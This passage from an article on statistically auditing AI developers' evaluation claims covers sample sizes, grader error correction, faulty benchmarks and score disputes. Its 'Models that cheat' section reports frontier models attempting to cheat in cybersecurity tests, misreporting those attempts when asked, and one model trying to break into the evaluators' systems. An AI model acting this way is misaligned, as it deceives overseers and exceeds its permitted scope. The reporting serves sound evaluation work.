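| Agreed rule | 100 | 1 or none is harmful | 19% | 4% |
| Agreed rule | 630 | 22 or fewer are harmful | 80% | 4% |

If the auditor looks only for a difference and sends 100 requests, an assistant that fails 5% of the time will pass more than 75% of the time. Under the agreed rule, the same assistant passes about 4% of the time with either sample. A larger sample then helps only a developer whose claim is accurate, which gives that developer a reason to want a thorough test.

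*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), which covers whether shrinking a model has changed its performance, makes the same point: "Failing to find such evidence is not evidence of equivalence". It recommends a standard method called two one-sided tests (TOST). The tester sets a margin in advance and concludes that two scores are equivalent only after ruling out a difference larger than the margin in either direction. The agreed rule for the invented assistant is the upper half of such a test, which requires the auditor to rule out rates of 5% or more. If the tolerance applied in both directions, the auditor would also have to rule out rates of 1% or less.

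Auditors need a reason for the margin they choose. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses a margin of three points on a 100-point scale of translation quality, which is about a fifth of a standard deviation of the scores and smaller than the usual disagreement between human raters.

Very large samples cause the opposite problem, because even a trivial difference can be statistically significant. With 100,000 requests to the invented assistant, a true rate of 3.2% would almost certainly differ significantly from 3.0%, although the difference would not matter to any school. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which uses more than 11,000 paired trials and so faces this problem, reports the tightest margin that its data support, rather than only whether they meet a chosen one. An auditor can do the same. If 19 of the 630 answers were harmful, the 95% upper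 limit on the true rate would be about 4.4%, which supports a margin of 1.4 percentage points. The pass mark should still come from the tolerance agreed beforehand.

The developer's figure has sampling error too. If its 2,000 requests were a random sample of harmful requests, 60 harmful answers (3.0%) would be compatible with a true rate from about 2.3% to 3.8%. Suppose the auditor sends 2,000 new requests and gets 80 harmful answers, or 4.0%. Two samples of this size from the same population would differ by at least that much about 8.5% of the time, so the auditor shouldn't accuse the developer of getting its figure wrong. Treating 3.0% as the exact true rate would ignore the developer's sampling error and put that chance at only about 1%. The assistant would also pass the agreed rule, since the upper limit on its rate is about 4.8%.

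### Sampling by group and weighting the results

If role-play requests make up 5% of harmful requests, a simple random sample of 630 harmful requests would contain only about 32 of them. The auditor can do better with stratified sampling, which means sampling role-play and other requests separately, then weighting the two rates by each group's share of all harmful requests.

The gain comes from putting more of the sample where the outcome is less predictable. The best share for each group is proportional to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of its answers. For the invented assistant, which fails on about 40% of role-play requests and 1.05% of the rest, the calculation is:

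- role-play: 0.05 × √(0.40 × 0.60) = 0.0245
- everything else: 0.95 × √(0.0105 × 0.9895) = 0.0968

Role-play should therefore make up about 20% of the sample, four times its share of the population. With this split, 315 requests give a standard error of about 0.68 percentage points, the same as 630 drawn at random.

Suppose the auditor sends 64 role-play requests and 251 others, and gets 26 harmful answers from the first group and 3 from the second. The raw rate is 29 in 315, or 9.2%, which describes only the auditor's deliberately unbalanced sample. The weighted rate is

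0.05 × 26/64 + 0.95 × 3/251 ≈ 3.2%.

The pass mark of 22 no longer applies, because a harmful answer outside role-play now counts almost five times as much as one within it. The auditor needs a confidence limit for the weighted rate, and three harmful answers in the larger group are not much to base it on, so sending more than 315 inputs would be wise.

Wrong guesses about the failure rates make the auditor's estimate less precise but don't bias it. The estimate will be biased if the population shares are wrong, and sending more requests won't fix that.

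Unequal sampling without proper weights can also distort a capability score. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) simulated 40-task samples from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects. Choosing projects with equal probability, regardless of how many tasks they had, made the average score three to four percentage points too low. Weighting the results by task difficulty after the draw, a technique called post-stratification, removed most of that bias.

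### Related requests count for less

The figure of 630 assumes independent requests. Auditors who need hundreds of new requests often write a few dozen and make variants of each by changing a name, a place or a product. If the assistant refuses one variant, it will probably refuse the others, so each extra variant adds less information than a new request would.

For families of m requests, the design effect measures how much this increases the variance of the average:

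design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ.

Here ρ (rho) is the correlation between the outcomes of two requests in the same family. It is 0 if the outcomes are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. With families of 10 and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. The auditor then needs about 1,760 requests (630 × 2.8) in 176 families, and the pass mark rises by the same factor, to about 62.

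Sending 630 requests in 63 families would give only as much information as 225 independent requests. If the auditor overlooked this, an assistant with a true rate of 5% would pass about one time in six, instead of one in 23.

Measured correlations between related problems vary widely. Qiu measured them for a small mathematics model on GSM-Symbolic, which creates many versions of each school mathematics problem by changing the details. The correlation between versions of the same problem was about 0.74. When Qiu drew 100 problems from 100 templates, the standard deviation of the score was 2.7 percentage points. With 10 versions from each of 10 templates, it was 9.2 points, and ordinary 95% confidence intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time. On SWE-bench Verified, the correlation between tasks from the same software project was typically below 0.04.

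An auditor therefore has to estimate the correlation from a pilot or from earlier tests. Qiu tested this approach by predicting the spread of scores from pilot data and comparing the prediction with held-out data. For the 10-template design, the simple formula predicted a standard deviation 2.77 times that of the 100-template design, but the measured ratio was 3.52. The 100-template design used a large share of the available templates, which made its scores unusually stable. A formula that allowed for this predicted 3.49. An auditor who draws from a practically unlimited population can use the simple formula.

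After a test, the auditor can estimate the effect of families from the results. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, which take the ordinary variance and add a term for every pair of items in the same family:

SE² = SE²(ordinary) + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄).

The sum runs over pairs of different items i and j from the same family, sᵢ is the score on item i, and s̄ is the average score. If scores within a family tend to be high or low together, most of the products are positive and the error grows. Miller calculated the ordinary and clustered errors for Anthropic models on three public benchmarks. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, the clustered error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. It was 1.88 times the ordinary one on MGSM, which repeats each mathematics question in several languages, and 1.10 times on the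 reading test RACE-H.

Clustered standard errors need a reasonable number of families. When Qiu estimated uncertainty by resampling whole families, the 95% intervals contained the true score 85% of the time with 10 templates and never with a single software project, because one project gives no information about how projects differ. Writing more families is better than correcting for too few.

### New requests or repeated answers

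The auditor's result varies for two reasons: some requests are more likely to draw harmful answers than others, and the answer to the same request varies. Miller separates them in a formula for the variance of the average over n requests with K answers each:

variance = (variance between requests + variance within a request / K) / n.

Repeating each request reduces only the variance within requests. In an earlier version of the invented test, 40 of 2,000 requests always drew a harmful answer, 100 drew one in a fifth of tries, and 1,860 never did. The variance between requests is 0.0211, and the average variance within a request is 0.0080. Collecting five answers per request instead of one lowers the total from 0.0291 to 0.0211 + 0.0080/5 = 0.0227, a reduction of 22%.

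The 10,000 answers from that test are therefore about as informative as single answers to 2,560 different requests. An auditor who treated them as 10,000 independent answers would understate the error by about half. If new requests are easy to write, the auditor should write more of them and send each one only once.

The International Network recommends running each item several times. Repeating items makes more sense when new ones are expensive or answers are very inconsistent. In Miller's example, where the chance of success on a question is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, two answers per question reduce the variance of the average score by a third and four reduce it by half. No number of repeats can reduce it by more than two-thirds.

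Lowering the temperature makes the answers more consistent, but Miller advises against doing it for that purpose. It changes the model's behaviour, and it can turn variation between answers to the same question into variation between questions, which repeating each question can't reduce. The agreed claim for the invented assistant also specifies default settings.

The same split explains why a rerun of the developer's requests should match the developer's result more closely than a test on new requests. The requests are identical, so the only expected variation is in how the model answers each one. With the variances above, if the first run gave 60 harmful answers, a rerun should usually give between 49 and 71. A count of 75 would suggest that something had changed, though it would be unremarkable on 2,000 new requests.

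NIST found that testers often overlook this distinction. Its AI 800-3 guidance reports that the usual simple method is valid for claims about similar questions in general but gives unnecessarily wide error bars for claims about a fixed benchmark. NIST also shows how a statistical model can separate the two kinds of variation. The models it tested averaged roughly 83% on two sets of reasoning tasks. On questions about simple tables, their accuracy varied more from one question to the next, but they answered each question fairly consistently. On logic questions, their accuracy varied less between questions and their answers to the same question varied more, so repeated answers would have been more useful there.

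### The debate over error bars

Everyone in this debate agrees that test results need error bars, but they disagree about how to calculate them. Miller relies on the central limit theorem, which states that the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve. So the 95% interval is the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Miller also gives a formula for planning comparisons between two models. In one example, testers need about 970 questions to detect a difference of three percentage points 80% of the time.

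Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, accept confidence intervals based on the central limit theorem for benchmarks with thousands of questions, but not for the small, specialised ones that are becoming common. They simulated tests with known true scores and checked how often each kind of interval contained the true score. With 100 independent questions, nominal 95% intervals based on the theorem contained it 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they did worse. The clustered version of these intervals also failed on small tests.

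When failure rates are low, this criticism still matters for samples much larger than 100 requests, because precision depends largely on the number of harmful answers. Suppose an auditor gets one harmful answer in 100. The bell-curve interval runs from −1.0% to 3.0%. Its lower end is impossible, and its upper end seems to rule out the 5% that the auditor is worried about. The Wilson interval, one of the methods that Bowyer and colleagues recommend, runs from 0.2% to 5.4%. Even with 19 harmful answers in 630, the upper ends still differ, at 4.4% for the bell-curve interval and 4.7% for the Wilson interval.

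Bowyer and colleagues deliberately give no sample size above which the theorem is safe. They argue that the better methods are just as easy to use and do no worse on large tests. This argument seems decisive for a simple failure rate, because Wilson intervals take one line of code. For small clustered tests, they recommend a Bayesian model of the families, which starts from explicit assumptions about the rates and updates them with the data. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, offers a related framework for tests with nested groups. These models are more flexible, but the auditor has to defend their assumptions.

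Bowyer and colleagues also prefer Wilson intervals to exact binomial ones, which they consider too wide. But an auditor who has promised to accept a false claim at most 5% of the time has good reason to prefer the exact calculation, because it guarantees that limit for every true rate of 5% or more, whereas Wilson intervals meet it only approximately.

Official guidance supports reporting error bars but doesn't choose between the methods. The International Network tells evaluators to report standard errors, confidence intervals or their Bayesian equivalent and, where possible, to use power analysis, the kind of calculation that produced the 630. In January 2026, NIST published AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated benchmarks. Its notice of the draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, lists analysing and reporting results as one of the draft's three parts.

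### Stopping early

The auditor can save some requests without any new statistics by stopping once the invented assistant gives its 23rd harmful answer, because it can no longer pass. If the true rate were 10%, that would typically happen after about 230 requests.

Stopping early to accept the claim requires more care. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that repeated checks undermine ordinary confidence intervals as well as p-values. In simulations for *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026), two standard methods for ranking models kept their error rates below 4% when applied once, at a planned point, but repeated checking alone caused them to fail.

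A sequential test allows for repeated checks from the start. The best known is Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test from 1945, which Zhou and colleagues adapt for their search for weak groups. To test an average instead, the auditor draws every request at random from the whole target population. For the invented assistant, the auditor would:

1. Start with an evidence score of 1.
2. Multiply it by 0.03/0.05 = 0.6 after each harmful answer.
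3. Multiply it by 0.97/0.95 ≈ 1.021 after each harmless answer.
4. Accept the claim if the score reaches 20.
5. Stop without accepting it if the score falls to 0.2.

If the true rate is 5% or more, the score has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. On average, the test would take roughly 450 requests at a true rate of 3% and 275 at 5%, compared with 630 under the fixed plan. An assistant with a true rate of 3% would pass a little more than 80% of the time.

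Because of this flexibility, an assistant that gave only harmless answers would need 144 of them to pass, whereas 59 would rule out a 5% rate if the auditor had fixed that number in advance. Some runs take more than 630 requests, so the auditor needs to set a maximum. If the test reaches it without a decision, the claim remains unconfirmed.

A test needs fewer questions when the result isn't close. *Rank Confidence Sequences* used results from 395 models to work out which were in the top three. On MMLU, most were so far from third place that deciding for all of them took only 6.2% of the questions in a complete evaluation. For the 20 best models alone, it took 31% of the questions needed to evaluate those 20 fully, because their scores were closer together.

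Sequential tests assume that the system stays the same and that requests arrive in random order. An auditor who sends all the ordinary requests before the role-play could reach 20 without testing the weak spot. Requests in families also break the calculation, because each answer no longer counts as separate evidence. Human graders have to score answers as they arrive, because the auditor can't decide whether to stop until the latest ones are scored. The extra computing is a smaller burden. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) reports that repeated checks add some computing, but that savings in time and samples often outweigh it.

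### Methods from election and financial audits

Election officials use a similar idea in risk-limiting audits. They compare randomly chosen paper ballots with the reported result and keep going until the evidence for that result is strong enough. If it never is, they count every ballot by hand. This limits the chance that a wrong result goes uncorrected, but only if the paper record is trustworthy and officials are willing to carry out the full count.

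The invented developer's log of 2,000 answers is like a box of ballots. An auditor could rescore the answers in random order until it was clear that fewer than 100 were harmful, or until all of them had been rescored. A live assistant can produce new answers indefinitely, so an auditor can't resolve an unclear result by checking every answer.

*Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) points out that in both election and financial audits, most errors are zero or small but a few can be large, which makes bell-curve approximations unreliable. Both kinds of auditor can therefore sample in proportion to how large an error could be. In a financial audit, a $1 million account is then a thousand times as likely to be selected as a $1,000 account. This method would help an AI auditor if the developer reported an average over 200 types of request, weighted by how often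 users send each type, because the auditor could sample the common types more often. It would not help with the invented 3.0%, because every answer counts equally.

*Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) extends the approach to cases where the auditor has other information about which records are likely to be wrong, such as an AI system's predictions. The auditor samples suspicious records more often and gives each one less weight in the estimate to compensate. The interval remains valid after every record, so the auditor can stop once it is narrow enough. In the invented log, the auditor could concentrate on answers that an automated grader found borderline. Good predictions narrow the interval and poor ones waste effort, but the result is valid either way as long as every record has a known, nonzero chance of selection.

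## Running the test, scoring it and explaining a difference

The auditor of the invented assistant is ready to send 630 requests and will accept the reported 3.0% if no more than 22 answers are harmful. That pass mark assumes that the auditor sets up the test properly and labels every answer correctly. A wrong setting, or a grader that makes a few mistakes in every hundred answers, can lead the auditor to reject an accurate claim.

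### The order of work

Working in this order helps the auditor avoid such errors, or at least notice them.

1. Fix the plan. Write down the requests, the settings, the pass mark, the scoring instructions, the version of the grader, and the rules for time-outs and invalid requests. Date the plan and give a copy to someone outside the team.
2. Reproduce a small part of the company's result.
3. Run the full sample in random order, and don't rerun a request because its answer was unwelcome.
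4. Keep the transcripts, including times, version numbers, error messages and any answers that the auditor later excludes.
5. Score the answers blind.
6. Have people check a random part of the scores.

The second step helps the auditor find set-up errors before it has to defend a result. According to *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests advanced models, ran the Chinese company Z.ai's GLM-5.2 model on its own servers. It reproduced Z.ai's published results on two benchmarks to rule out configuration errors. For mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai supplies. Scores were 5–10% lower without it, so an auditor who didn't know about the prompt might have accused Z.ai of exaggerating.

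In the invented audit, rerunning only the 60 requests that drew harmful answers would give a misleading result. Suppose again that 40 of the 2,000 requests always draw a harmful answer and 100 do so a fifth of the time. The 60 would then be the 40 that always do and about 20 of the other 100. On a rerun, only about four of those 20 would draw a harmful answer again, so the count would fall from 60 to about 44 with no change in the assistant. Rerunning a random 200 of the 2,000 requests avoids this problem. It should give about six harmful answers, or about 18 if someone has left the filters off.

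In blind scoring, graders don't know the reported figure, the running count of harmful answers, or whether an answer came from the developer's requests or the auditor's. A grader who knows that one more harmful answer will fail the assistant may hesitate over a borderline case. The auditor can also mix in answers from other systems and answers that experts have already labelled, to see whether the graders become stricter or more lenient over time.

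### How grader errors change the rate

With thousands of answers to score, most testers use an automated grader. Its sensitivity is the share of harmful answers that it catches, and its specificity is the share of harmless answers that it correctly passes. Suppose the invented audit uses a grader with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%, so it wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers. If the true rate is 3.0%, the grader will report

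0.03 × 0.90 + 0.97 × 0.02 = 0.0464, or about 4.6%.

That is 29 of 630 answers, about 17 of them harmful and 12 harmless. The pass mark is 22, so the assistant fails even though the claim is accurate. Its chance of passing has dropped from 80% to about 10%.

Most of the error comes from false alarms because there are 32 harmless answers for every harmful one. This grader will overstate any true rate below about 17% and understate any above it. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the formula for this threshold, (1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity), which is 0.02/0.12 here. Most harm rates that companies publish are low, so an uncorrected grader will often make a system look worse than it is.

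The developer's figure may have the same problem. If the invented developer got its 3.0% from this grader and didn't correct that figure, the true rate would be about 1.1%. The auditor should find out how the developer scored the answers before comparing the two results.

Lee and colleagues recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true rate ≈ (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

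For the 29 flagged answers, this gives (0.046 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1), or about 3.0%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) writes the same formula as the observed rate minus the false-alarm rate, divided by the sensitivity minus the false-alarm rate. In this form, it is easier to see that the auditor subtracts the flags that would appear even if every answer were harmless, then scales up the remainder to allow for harmful answers that the grader missed.

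The correction is very sensitive to the specificity, which the auditor has to estimate.

| Specificity of the grader | Corrected rate from 29 flags in 630 |
|---|---|
| 97% | 1.8% |
| 98% | 3.0% |
| 99% | 4.0% |

To estimate sensitivity and specificity, the auditor compares the grader's labels with human labels on a calibration set of answers. Lee and colleagues include the uncertainty from that set in the standard error of the corrected rate:

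SE = √[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

Here p is the observed rate among n answers and θ is the corrected rate. The specificity q₀ comes from m₀ harmless answers, and the sensitivity q₁ from m₁ harmful ones. (Lee and colleagues also adjust the counts slightly, which matters for small calibration sets.)

If experts label 300 harmless answers and 100 harmful ones, the standard error is 1.3 percentage points and the one-sided 95% upper limit is 5.1%. The auditor can't rule out a rate of 5.0%, and so can't accept the claim. If the experts label 1,000 harmless answers instead, the limit falls to 4.7% and the auditor can accept the claim. Labelling more harmful answers would hardly lower the limit, because the formula multiplies their contribution by θ², which is less than 0.001. For this grader, the most efficient calibration set has about 15 harmless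 answers for each harmful one. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot set first, perhaps ten of each kind, and using it to choose the proportions.

In an audit of 630 answers, experts should probably read every answer and use the grader as a second opinion, because correcting the grader's scores would require labeling 1,100 answers. Correction is more useful when the test has many thousands of answers. It still depends on the human labels being right, so two people should label each answer independently and a third should settle their disagreements.

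### When the correction fails

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, examines graders for which the correction makes the estimate worse. The formula's denominator, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, is a measure of test quality called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses. The invented grader's J is 0.88. If it were 0.3, dividing by it would multiply any error in the numerator by more than three.

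A grader may also be better at judging one model's answers than another's. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the mix of answers changes if the grader's mistakes depend only on whether an answer is truly right or wrong. If that held, an auditor could reuse one calibration set for many models. Fiedler tested this on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice benchmark. One grader, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B. Using one calibration set for both models led to the confident but false conclusion that the better model was worse.

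The auditor should measure the grader's error rates on answers from the system under test rather than take them from the company's own validation, particularly if the company measured them on an earlier version of the assistant. Those answers should include enough role-play, because a grader could easily misclassify a working recipe in a story as harmless fiction.

Prediction-powered inference corrects the result differently. In its simplest form, people label a random part of the answers, and the auditor takes the rate they find, adds the grader's rate on all the answers and subtracts the grader's rate on the labelled part. Suppose people find 9 harmful answers in 300, or 3.0%. The grader flags 5.0% of the same 300 but 4.6% of the whole sample. The estimate is 3.0% + 4.6% − 5.0% = 2.6%. A refined version performed better than the Rogan–Gladen correction in Fiedler's simulations with weak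 graders. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) examines estimators meant to give more precise results from the same number of human labels. Fiedler still advises treating every estimate with more caution when the grader is weak, rather than just switching formulas.

### Models that cheat

A grader can label the outcome of a task correctly and still give the model credit for something it didn't do. If a developer reports that its agent completed 60% of a set of tasks, but 10% of all runs succeeded by cheating, the agent completed only 50% properly. Models have many opportunities to cheat in tests where they run code or browse the web, but few in refusal tests that use single messages.

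In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a study of cheating in its own cybersecurity tests. In these tests, a model has to find a "flag", a string of characters hidden in a simulated network, by hacking within set limits. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as going outside the task's scope, or breaking its explicit rules, to reach the goal by a shortcut. Nobody prompted the models to cheat. An automated monitor, itself a language model, checked the full record of each run, including the model's reasoning and actions, for attempts to cheat.

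AISI ran each model 475 times, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. AISI gives the rates in charts, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports them as follows.

| Model | Runs with an attempt to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
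| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

With 475 independent runs, the margin of error is about three percentage points at the top of the table and a little over two at the bottom. Chance could explain the differences between the three OpenAI models, but probably not the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview. Cheating rates did not consistently rise or fall with capability, and AISI thinks the details of each model's training matter more.

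AISI describes these rates as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some attempts. To estimate how many it missed, AISI tested the monitor on runs in which people had already found cheating. It also revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms. But the rates are lower bounds only if few false alarms remain. A monitor that wrongly flagged 2% of honest runs would add nearly two percentage points to each model's figure, just as the invented grader inflated the 3.0%. AISI's post doesn't give the monitor's miss rate or its false-alarm rate.

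The figures also count failed attempts to cheat. AISI reads transcripts by hand before it publishes any capability result, and says that to the best of its knowledge no model has cheated successfully in the results it reports.

Asking a model what it did is a poor substitute for reading the transcript. When AISI asked the models about their attempts, they didn't consistently report them, and described them as wrong less than half the time. The models' written reasoning wasn't much better evidence. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of the forbidden action in 40% of cases, and Opus 4.7 had written no reasoning in 87%.

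CAISI built a similar tool to search its own logs for cheating, and people confirmed each successful case the tool reported. Some models had found published solutions, and others had exploited the grader. CAISI recommends that testers review transcripts, close loopholes in the tasks and state the rules clearly in the prompt. Clear rules also make it easier to decide how to score a run, which matters because METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol changed so much depending on how METR treated cheating.

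In the most serious attempt in AISI's study, one model responded to an unsolvable task by running code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. The task was unsolvable because the testers had misconfigured it.

### Faulty test items

A benchmark item can be faulty because the task is impossible, the answer key is wrong, or the tests reject correct work. Two audits by OpenAI in 2026 found many such faults in popular programming benchmarks.

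Each of SWE-bench Verified's 500 problems comes with a set of tests, and a model solves the problem only if its code passes all of them. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 59.4%:

- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and insisted on details that the problem never mentioned. One problem's tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that uses another name fails.
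- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for work that the problem didn't request. One problem describes a single bug, but its tests cover three.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

OpenAI chose problems that the model often failed, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The audit found 82 faulty problems, which is at least 16% of the 500. Reviewing mostly failures also tends to find the faults that make scores too low. This part of the audit would have missed problems that a model passed too easily, although OpenAI separately found evidence of contamination. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning drew on release notes for the software.

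OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a newer set with 731 public tasks. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew that recommendation. An automated filter had flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents then examined each one, and a researcher made the final decisions, which classed 200 as broken. Five engineers also reviewed every flagged task, forming their own opinions before seeing the automated analysis, and judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken overall. The faults included overly strict tests, prompts that left out requirements, misleading prompts, and tests so weak that an incomplete solution could pass.

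The best models had reached 80.3% on this benchmark, or about 587 tasks. If 200 to 249 tasks are broken, only 482 to 531 are sound, so a model with that score must have passed at least 56 broken tasks, and perhaps more than 100, even if it solved every sound one. Broken tasks were raising scores as well as lowering them. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

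The equivalent fault in the invented audit would be to include a request that isn't on the developer's list of prohibited uses. Suppose 12 of the 630 requests ask for legal lock-picking advice, the assistant answers them, and the grader labels the answers harmful. The count would rise from 19 to 31 and the assistant would fail. The auditor should remove such requests, but people who haven't seen the answers should decide which ones to remove. If the auditor re-examines only the requests whose answers were labeled harmful, every correction will lower the rate.

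### Faults in the auditor's own software

The auditor's software can contain faults. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) describe those they found in their own software while testing each of five public safety benchmarks on two small open models. They made small changes to the questions, only some of which should have changed the answers, and checked whether the scores moved as expected. They found five kinds of failure, none of which a reader could have detected from the reported numbers.

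| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| A change never reaches the model | The software relabelled the answer options, but on two benchmarks the scoring program built its own prompt and ignored the new labels. |
| A script misreads the answers | It could interpret only 44% of one model's answers on a truthfulness test and counted the rest as wrong. |
| The scoring doesn't follow the benchmark's rules | A model scored 0.99 on a stereotype test. This looked like excellent fairness but meant that the model nearly always preferred the stereotype. |
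| The error bars ignore pairing | The calculation treated the original and altered versions of a question as unrelated, which made the error bars unreliable. |
| The measure has two opposite meanings | One model's score stayed the same when the people in the questions changed. This could mean a broken benchmark or a perfectly fair model. |

Li and colleagues introduced one scoring bug while fixing another. The new program searched for two possible answers among the model's 50 most likely next tokens. Usually neither was there, so the program defaulted to the most common answer. They noticed the bug only when they inspected the raw output.

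They then applied a six-point check. It asks whether:

1. the changes reach the scorer and the software can read at least 95% of the answers,
2. the original score is clearly better than guessing,
3. the scores move enough for a ratio between them to mean anything,
4. the error bars respect pairing,
5. the report states whether the benchmark's answers are supposed to change, and
6. the testers have checked each repair for new faults.

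None of the ten combinations qualified as confirmatory evidence. Three were ineligible, three relied on a scorer that nobody had validated, two failed a numerical check, and two were exploratory. None could have qualified, because Li and colleagues had not fully implemented the last two checks. This result doesn't show that the benchmarks are bad, and one case study with two models is too little to establish how common these faults are elsewhere.

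Their main recommendation, which is useful for any audit, is that auditors publish a log of every fault they found, with the wrong number readers would have seen, how the auditors found the fault, and how much fixing it changed the result. In the invented audit, an entry might record that a script had counted empty replies as refusals until someone read the transcripts, and that resending those requests raised the count of harmful answers from 18 to 21.

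### An order for explaining a gap

If the auditor's result still differs from the company's after these checks, the auditor has to find out why. Eight explanations are worth testing, in this order.

| Possible cause | How to check it |
|---|---|
| Settings | Compare prompts, temperature, filters and reasoning effort with the company's records, then rerun some items with its values. |
| Scaffold (the software that gives a model tools and memory) | Run the same items in both scaffolds. |
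| Compute | Compare the tokens, time and attempts allowed for each item. |
| Item set | Run the company's items and the auditor's on the same system. |
| Grader | Have each side's grader score the other side's transcripts. |
| Chance | Calculate how often two tests of this size would differ by this much. |
| Changed model | Compare version records and, if necessary, run an identity test. |
| Selective reporting | Ask for every run, version and benchmark that the company tried before it published the figure. |

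The auditor can test the first five explanations by changing one thing at a time. Chance comes next because the calculation assumes the two tests were otherwise alike. Checking for a changed model or selective reporting usually requires the company's records. The auditor should rule out the innocent explanations before accusing the company of selective reporting.

Suppose the auditor counts 36 harmful answers among the invented assistant's 630, or 5.7%, while the developer's grader counts only 25 in the same transcripts, or 4.0%. Scoring therefore accounts for 1.7 of the 2.7 percentage points between the auditor's result and the reported 3.0%. Chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the remaining 1.0 point more than a fifth of the time. The auditor can then concentrate on the 11 disputed answers and decide which meet the agreed definition of harm.

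### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model could solve more than 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI's o3*, reports that Epoch released its own result of about 10% on April 18, 2025, after o3 had become available to the public.

Gülen reported in *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”* (2025) that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had attributed the company's higher score to aggressive use of computing power while the model worked on each problem. OpenAI also said that it had tuned the released version of the model for speed.

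Epoch's explanations overlap with OpenAI's. In a statement reproduced in BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*, Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a more powerful scaffold, more computing, or a different set of problems. An older version of FrontierMath had 180 problems, and the one Epoch used had 290. Scaffolds may matter a lot on this benchmark. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* describes a similar gap for the smaller o3-mini, which solved 32% of the problems in OpenAI's test with a Python tool and 11% in Epoch's scaffold.

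Chance does not plausibly explain the difference. If the model OpenAI tested solved 45 of 180 problems and the one Epoch tested solved 29 of 290, two equally good models would differ by that much far less than once in a thousand comparisons.

The model had certainly changed. ARC Prize had tested a preview of o3 on its own puzzles, using what it described as close to the maximum resources. It later said that the public o3 was a different model, tuned for chat and product use, and that every released version was smaller than the one it had tested.

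The evidence for selective reporting is weaker. The results OpenAI published in December included a lower figure that matched Epoch's, as BusinessGhana points out, but the 25% received most of the attention. OpenAI also had an advantage over outside testers. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* states that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the questions and has the solutions to all but 50. This access doesn't prove that OpenAI trained on the questions. A reasonable check would be to compare the model's scores on the 50 questions whose solutions OpenAI doesn't have with its scores on the others, though 50 questions could reveal only a large difference.

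The 25% was probably a true result for a system the public never received. Nobody has published a test that changes only one of the compute, the scaffold and the model, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the 15-point gap. If the claim had specified the version and the compute, as the invented developer's claim now does, Epoch could have tested it directly or said at once that it couldn't.

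### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

The o3 dispute was about one score on one benchmark. In April 2026, CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, and disagreed with its developer about the model's overall capability, as measured by many scores. DeepSeek's results put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI's put it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

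CAISI used the settings that DeepSeek recommends. To rule out set-up errors, it reproduced DeepSeek's published result on the GPQA-Diamond science questions, where the two sides' tests overlapped most closely. Their disagreement came mainly from benchmarks that DeepSeek had not reported.

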